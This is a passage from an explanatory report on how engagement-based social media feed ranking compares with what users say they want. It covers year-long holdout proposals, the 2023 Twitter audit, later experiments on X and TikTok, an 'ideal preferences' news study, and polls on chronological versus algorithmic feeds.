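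Randomly assigning users to two ranking formulas also removes part of the problem, because users in both groups have friends on the app and find it similarly hard to leave. A difference in how often the groups return therefore comes from the formulas. But that difference is harder to detect when people feel unable to leave, because they will keep returning even if the feed gets worse. Random assignment also doesn't solve the problem of self-control, since one formula may bring people back more often by being more tempting.

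### What a year-long holdout would have to measure

The most detailed proposal for addressing these problems comes from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2025 it defined long-term user value as serving people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats the settings users choose as the best evidence of these, where such data exist. It also accepts surveys, predictions based on surveys, and the accounts people choose to follow. Behaviour that merely correlates with what people seem to like does not meet its standard, so a high return rate would not by itself prove long-term value.

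*Better Feeds*, the institute's main report, turns this into a test. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to start a new holdout every year and keep its members on the feed as it stood at the start for at least 12 months. The only exceptions would be changes made specifically to prevent immediate harm, such as the worsening of an eating disorder, and that don't increase engagement or revenue. Everyone else would get the platform's updates as usual. At a minimum, the platform would compare three things:

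- the share of each group that still uses the app daily, for example after 1, 6 and 12 months
- what people in each group say about their experiences and satisfaction
- measures of wider harms or benefits, such as well-being or conflict

The platform would publish the overall results without having to reveal what it had changed. An independent auditor would check each year that the holdout group resembled other users and that engineers had kept the group's old feed working properly. Without this check, a company could make its new feed look good by neglecting the old one.

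If 80% of users remain active after a year, about 26,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, by the rule of thumb used earlier for well-being. Moehring and colleagues would include extra people from higher-risk groups, including minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users. These extra people matter because the self-control problem varies so much between users that an average could hide it.

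A holdout of this kind measures the combined effect of a whole year's changes, so it can't show which of them helped. It also compares the new feed only with last year's. If last year's feed was already hard to stop using, a platform could pass the test every year without fixing that problem. A second group with a different design, such as autoplay turned off, would be a more useful comparison.

The surveys would also have to include people who leave. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 users. On the old feed, 900 remain after a year and 60% of them, or 540 people, are satisfied. On the new feed, 800 remain and 65% of them, or 520 people, are satisfied. The new feed would look better in a survey of current users, even though it has fewer satisfied users and has lost twice as many people.

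The platform could also borrow measures from the experiments on self-control and social traps. It could ask people at the start of a week how much they want to use the app, then compare their answers with their actual use. It could offer both groups the same time limits and count how many people keep them. It could also ask people about regret and whether they would prefer that everyone they know stopped using the app. If the new feed brought more people back but also widened the gap between intended and actual use, the extra visits would be a poor reason to keep it.

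## Comparing engagement ranking with what users say they want

Outsiders can test a feed by asking users about the posts it shows them and the posts a simpler rule would have shown them, though only a platform can run a year-long holdout.

### How to audit a feed from outside

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the posts that the ranker would show a user, before the user sees them.
2. At the same moment, collect the posts that this user would see under a simpler rule, such as newest first. These posts are the baseline.
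3. Mix the two sets and ask the user the same questions about every post, without revealing which set it came from.
4. Compare the average answers for the two sets.

Each user rates posts from both feeds, so people who rate everything generously don't bias the comparison. Mixing the posts keeps users from favouring the feed they think they prefer, and means they are about equally tired when they rate each set. Users also rate every post in the sample, including those they would have scrolled past, which a platform's own surveys often leave out.

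The meaning of the result depends on the baseline. A baseline of the newest posts from accounts the user follows already reflects the user's choices, so a ranker has to improve on those choices to score higher. Random posts would be much easier to beat. Short-video apps are harder to audit against a baseline of followed accounts because many of their videos come from accounts the user doesn't follow. An auditor could instead use a new account's feed as the baseline, but that would test only whether personalisation helps.

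Users can also compare whole feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw two versions of their own Twitter feed side by side. One kept Twitter's engagement ranking, and the other ranked posts by values the person had rated in a survey. Participants earned a bonus if they correctly identified all four value-ranked feeds they saw. Comparing whole feeds takes account of how posts work together, but people can recognise a feed that matches their values without wanting to use it.

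### The Twitter audit of February 2023

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) applied the four steps to Twitter. They recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked timeline while an overlay hid the posts from view. They also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They left out adverts.

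Each participant then rated about twenty posts in random order. For every post, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, with "yes" counting as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. They also said what emotions the author expressed and how the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they answered further questions, such as whether the author was hostile to the other political side.

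Users rated posts in the engagement-ranked feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than posts in the chronological feed. But they rated the engagement-ranked feed's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political posts.

### What these effect sizes mean

A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from one post to another. If users answered "yes" to 45% of chronological posts, "indifferent" to 30% and "no" to 25%, with each step between answers worth one point, the standard deviation would be about 0.81 points. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations would then be about 0.05 points, equivalent to 5 posts in every 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". With the same spread of answers, a loss of 0.18 standard deviations would be equivalent to about 15 political posts in every 100 moving down one step.

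The last column of the table restates each effect size as roughly how many times in 100 a random post from the engagement-ranked timeline would score higher than a random post from the other timeline. If the timelines were equally good, the number would be 50. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of answers on such short scales.

| What users judged | Difference from chronological, in standard deviations | Wins in 100 for the engagement-ranked post |
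|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted posts like it, all posts | +0.06 | 52 |
| Whether they wanted posts like it, political posts | −0.18 | 45 |
| Anger the author expressed, all posts | +0.47 | 63 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts | +0.75 | 70 |
| Anger they felt, all posts | +0.27 | 58 |
| Happiness they felt, all posts | +0.12 | 53 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | 57 |

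The ranker therefore changed how angry the posts were much more than how much people wanted them. Its 52 to 48 advantage is also modest, given that it could choose from a vast number of posts while the baseline took the ten newest. For political posts, the ranker did worse than this baseline.

People reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three, since platforms test their rankers partly by whether users return. The ranker seems to have selected posts that provoked a stronger reaction of any kind, and with political posts that reaction was mostly anger.

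Users can misjudge an author's tone, especially when they disagree with the author. So the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the posts, and the results were broadly similar.

### A timeline ranked by what users said

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on users' answers. They took each person's twenty or so posts and kept the ten with the highest scores for "want to see posts like it", choosing at random between ties. The simulated feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked timeline, and more happiness.

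Most of the fall in hostility came from removing posts by the other political side. Suppose a Democrat has a feed of 20 posts, including three in which Republicans attack Democrats and two in which Democrats attack Republicans. She says she doesn't want the first three, so the top ten includes none of them and one of the other two. Hostile posts have fallen from 25% to 10% of her feed, but posts attacking Republicans still make up 10%, and she no longer sees any of the Republicans' posts.

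The real results followed this pattern. The simulated timeline had fewer posts from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side, but about the same share of attacks on opponents. Users' opinions of the two sides were not clearly different after reading it than after reading the engagement-ranked timeline. A platform that gave people what they ask for could therefore report that hostility had fallen while showing them fewer posts from people they disagree with.

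This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where the ranker favoured users' own racial or religious group more than the users themselves did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. If so, asking people to think more carefully about what they want won't remove that preference.

The side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, the timeline had much less hostility and did not show users more of their own side. Ties are common when there are only three possible answers, so a platform can use them to pursue a second aim while giving up little of the first.

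The simulation also had only about twenty posts to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. Users might welcome civil posts from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. The simulation used people's actual answers, but a real feed would have to predict them, and such predictions are often weak. Both the benefit and the side effect might therefore be smaller in a real feed.

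### How far the audit reaches

The participants came from a website for paid online tasks. They were more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and younger, with 53% aged 18 to 34 compared with 33% in a national survey. Rating twenty posts one after another is also unlike scrolling, where people skip most posts and may remember only one or two.

The chronological baseline also reflects the ranker's influence, because people follow accounts that the ranker has shown them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, measured this in an experiment in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative political activists.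 When the researchers looked at what these people would see back on the chronological feed, conservative accounts supplied about 60% more of the posts than they did for people who had never switched. This estimate comes from a small subgroup, but it suggests that an audit with a chronological baseline will tend to understate a ranker's long-term effects.

X has rebuilt its ranker since the audit and now gives predicted replies much less weight relative to likes. If replies were a major reason angry posts ranked highly, today's feed might promote those posts less. Only a new audit could show whether it does, because the models that predict replies have also changed.

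### Later experiments on X

Gauthier and colleagues measured use and well-being, but did not ask people about individual posts. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. An overall measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Well-being did not clearly change.

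The algorithm also showed people posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, while showing posts from political activists 27% more often and posts from entertainment accounts about 21% more often. Most participants, including 68% of those who had started on the algorithmic feed, said they used X for serious news, so the algorithm seems to have cut back something they came for. But they may not have missed it, since people can say they use an app for news partly because it sounds better than using it for entertainment.

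Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X's feed as people scrolled. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. In all, 1,256 people completed the study. *Science* later published the experiment, as The Decoder reported in *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

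When the extension moved the hostile posts down, people rated their anger while scrolling about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. When it added hostile posts, both rose by similar amounts. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they made feeds less hostile. This is encouraging, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss of engagement. Users with less hostile feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. If real, that fall of about a sixth would matter to a platform.

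*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which aimed to reduce hostility between political groups by showing people more constructive material. The researchers tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 people who used X, Facebook or Reddit on a computer, over six months around the 2024 US election. One ranker favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources.

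Averaged over the five rankers, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations. People spent about 20 more seconds a day on X, 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being did not change. A feed that is better for society may therefore be one its users like a little less. The survey result covers all three platforms together, so it doesn't show whether the people who spent longer on X were the ones who had worse experiences. The extra time on X is therefore not clear evidence that people watch what they don't enjoy.

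### What TikTok users say about their feeds

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) combined short-video users' ratings with their viewing histories in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. Sixty-eight people used TikTok in a web browser for two ten-minute sessions and then rated both. In one session they saw their ordinary feed, and in the other a browser extension secretly removed some videos at random.

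| Videos removed | Participants | Average engagement rating, ordinary feed (1 to 7) | Average rating with videos removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 4.90 | 4.95 |
| 30% | 34 | 5.26 | 4.79 |

The table leaves out the 13 people who took part in person, because Masood and colleagues considered that group too small to analyse separately. Removing 5% of the videos made no clear difference to the rating, but removing 30% lowered it by about half a point.

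Removing videos at random should not make the remaining ones worse. Masood and colleagues suggest that TikTok arranges videos in a deliberate order, for example by keeping similar ones apart, and that removing some of them disrupted that order. The extension may also have made the feed less smooth to use. If order is the explanation, a feed can be better or worse than the average of its videos. An audit like the one on Twitter, in which people rate items one by one in random order, would not measure that difference.

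Participants also rated content quality slightly higher when the ordinary session differed more from what they had watched in the past. They knew they were in a study, which may have made them more open to something new. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a feed serves people best by showing them more of what they watched before.

The histories suggest that TikTok already varies what it shows. The researchers took 2.65 million videos from 100 people's histories and used a model that analyses sound and images to sort them into 100 groups of similar videos. On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on their top five groups. About four of those five were different the next day, and over six months the top five groups accounted for only about a fifth of viewing time. An auditor who examined a person's feed for one evening could therefore find it narrow, even if it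 was varied over six months.

Likes had little immediate effect on which videos came next. On average, the videos after a like were less similar to the liked video than those before it, possibly because seeing several similar videos in a row makes a person more likely to press like.

The only feed the study compared with TikTok's was the one with gaps. Participants were mostly aged 18 to 34, used Mac computers instead of phones, and gave their ratings straight after watching. Those ratings could show whether ten minutes had been engaging, but not whether participants would approve the next day of an evening spent watching. The Compass trial on YouTube Shorts doesn't show this either.

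### Recommending what people would ideally want

The closest thing to a direct test of engagement against endorsement used news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained two models on answers from 898 people. One predicted how much a person would "actually" want to read an article, and the other predicted how much they would "ideally" want to read it. The "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend an article with personal finance tips.

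In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants looked at 42 posts about articles and said which they were inclined to read now or save for later. The models used these responses to predict how much each person would want to read ten other articles. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be recommended the top "actual" choice, the top "ideal" choice or a random article. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article from the ten. Whatever they chose, they then had to read the recommended article, so people who had not wanted it rated it too.

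The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. Ratings run from 1 to 7. The last column gives approximate effect sizes, calculated from the published test results by assuming the two groups were the same size.

| Measure | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% | – |
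| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

People who got the "ideal" recommendation were also willing to pay 19% more per month for the service and trusted the company more. A platform that switched to ideal preferences would thus lose clicks and enjoyment, but its users would judge the experience more favourably afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this trade-off.

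The loss of clicks may be larger than it looks. Given a choice between the recommended article and a random one, 60% of people with an "ideal" recommendation preferred the random one. On a real feed, where they could simply skip the recommendation, many of them would never have read the article that they later said had made them better off. The benefit for a platform's users would then depend on how many of them could be persuaded to start reading such articles.

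The reported gain in feeling better off also calls for some caution. Someone who has just read about retirement savings may report a benefit because such articles are supposed to be good for people. Participants answered within minutes, before anyone could have acted on a finance tip. Even the "ideal" articles averaged just under 4, the middle of the scale, so most people did not feel they had gained much. The researchers asked whether people would use the service again, but did not observe whether they did.

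In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. Participants tended to blame the algorithm for prioritising engagement over quality, but the researchers could see from the mock feed that participants themselves chose posts from unreliable sources when these appeared.

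Each participant then designed a news feed for an imaginary person, balancing accuracy and variety against what that person would find entertaining or relevant. Participants rated these feeds as more satisfying and higher in quality than one built to maximise engagement. However, people may judge their own work generously, and it is easier to choose sensible news for someone else. The researchers also left out four people who showed no gap, so the study helps to explain the gap but can't show how common it is.

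### Preferences about the feed as a whole

Pollsters usually ask people what kind of feed they want, and the answers differ from the Twitter audit's findings. YouGov's 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. The heaviest social media users leaned towards algorithmic feeds. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on YouGov's findings from 30 August, adds that the preference for chronological order is closely linked to age. An earlier YouGov poll found a large age difference.

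| Group | Prefer chronological | Prefer algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 2026 | 46% | 26% |
| Heaviest users, 2026 | 38% | 44% |
| Adults under 30, earlier poll | 30% | 51% |
| Adults aged 30 and over, earlier poll | 57% | 16% |

The heaviest social media users may prefer algorithmic feeds because they are used to them, or they may use social media so much because they like what the algorithm shows them. Age could also explain part of the pattern if young people are more likely to be heavy users. Young people's views have also been changing. In March 2023, only 38% of adults under 30 preferred an algorithmic feed.

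Poll results also depend on how pollsters ask the question. When YouGov asked Americans about each kind of feed separately in 2023, 76% called chronological order a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic order, so at least 24% approved of both. A poll that makes people choose one feed hides this group, who might be happy with either or want to switch between them.

Before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 24% of participants used the chronological feed and 76% used the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed was the default, so some of the 76% may never have considered the alternative. Those who chose the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more frequent users of X. This last difference conflicts with YouGov's finding that heavy users lean towards algorithms, perhaps because frequent users of X are more likely to come for news than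 frequent users of video apps are.

A person can prefer a chronological feed and still rate the posts an algorithm selects slightly higher. They may want to see everything their friends post, to know when they have caught up, or to keep a company from deciding what they see. None of these reasons would affect how they rate a single post.

### How large the gap is

On Twitter in 2023, engagement ranking differed from what users said they wanted mainly on politics. The audit's two averages suggest the ranker did better on other subjects than its overall score implies. In later studies of X, about a third to a half of the posts people saw were political. If that was also true of both timelines in the audit, and ratings varied equally for all kinds of post, users must have rated the ranker's non-political posts roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations above the chronological ones. Engagement would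 then have been a fairly good guide to what people said they wanted from sport, jokes or hobbies, but a poor one for politics.

For news articles, the gap was larger but did not affect everyone. If Khambatta and colleagues' three groups were the same size, the two models picked different articles for about 58% of people. The other 42% would have received the same article from both, so a platform could serve their ideal preferences without losing any clicks. Averaged over all users, the gain in feeling better off would be about 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.37.

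It is less clear which users are worst served. In the Twitter audit, the ranked timeline was more partisan and hostile for users on both the left and the right. Older people object to algorithmic feeds more than younger people do, but they can often avoid them by switching or by using social media less. The heaviest users are the most likely to defend the algorithm, but they also spend the most time that they might later regret. Allcott and colleagues' estimates of unwanted use varied greatly between people, so a heavy user could prefer an algorithmic feed and still want to spend far less time on it.
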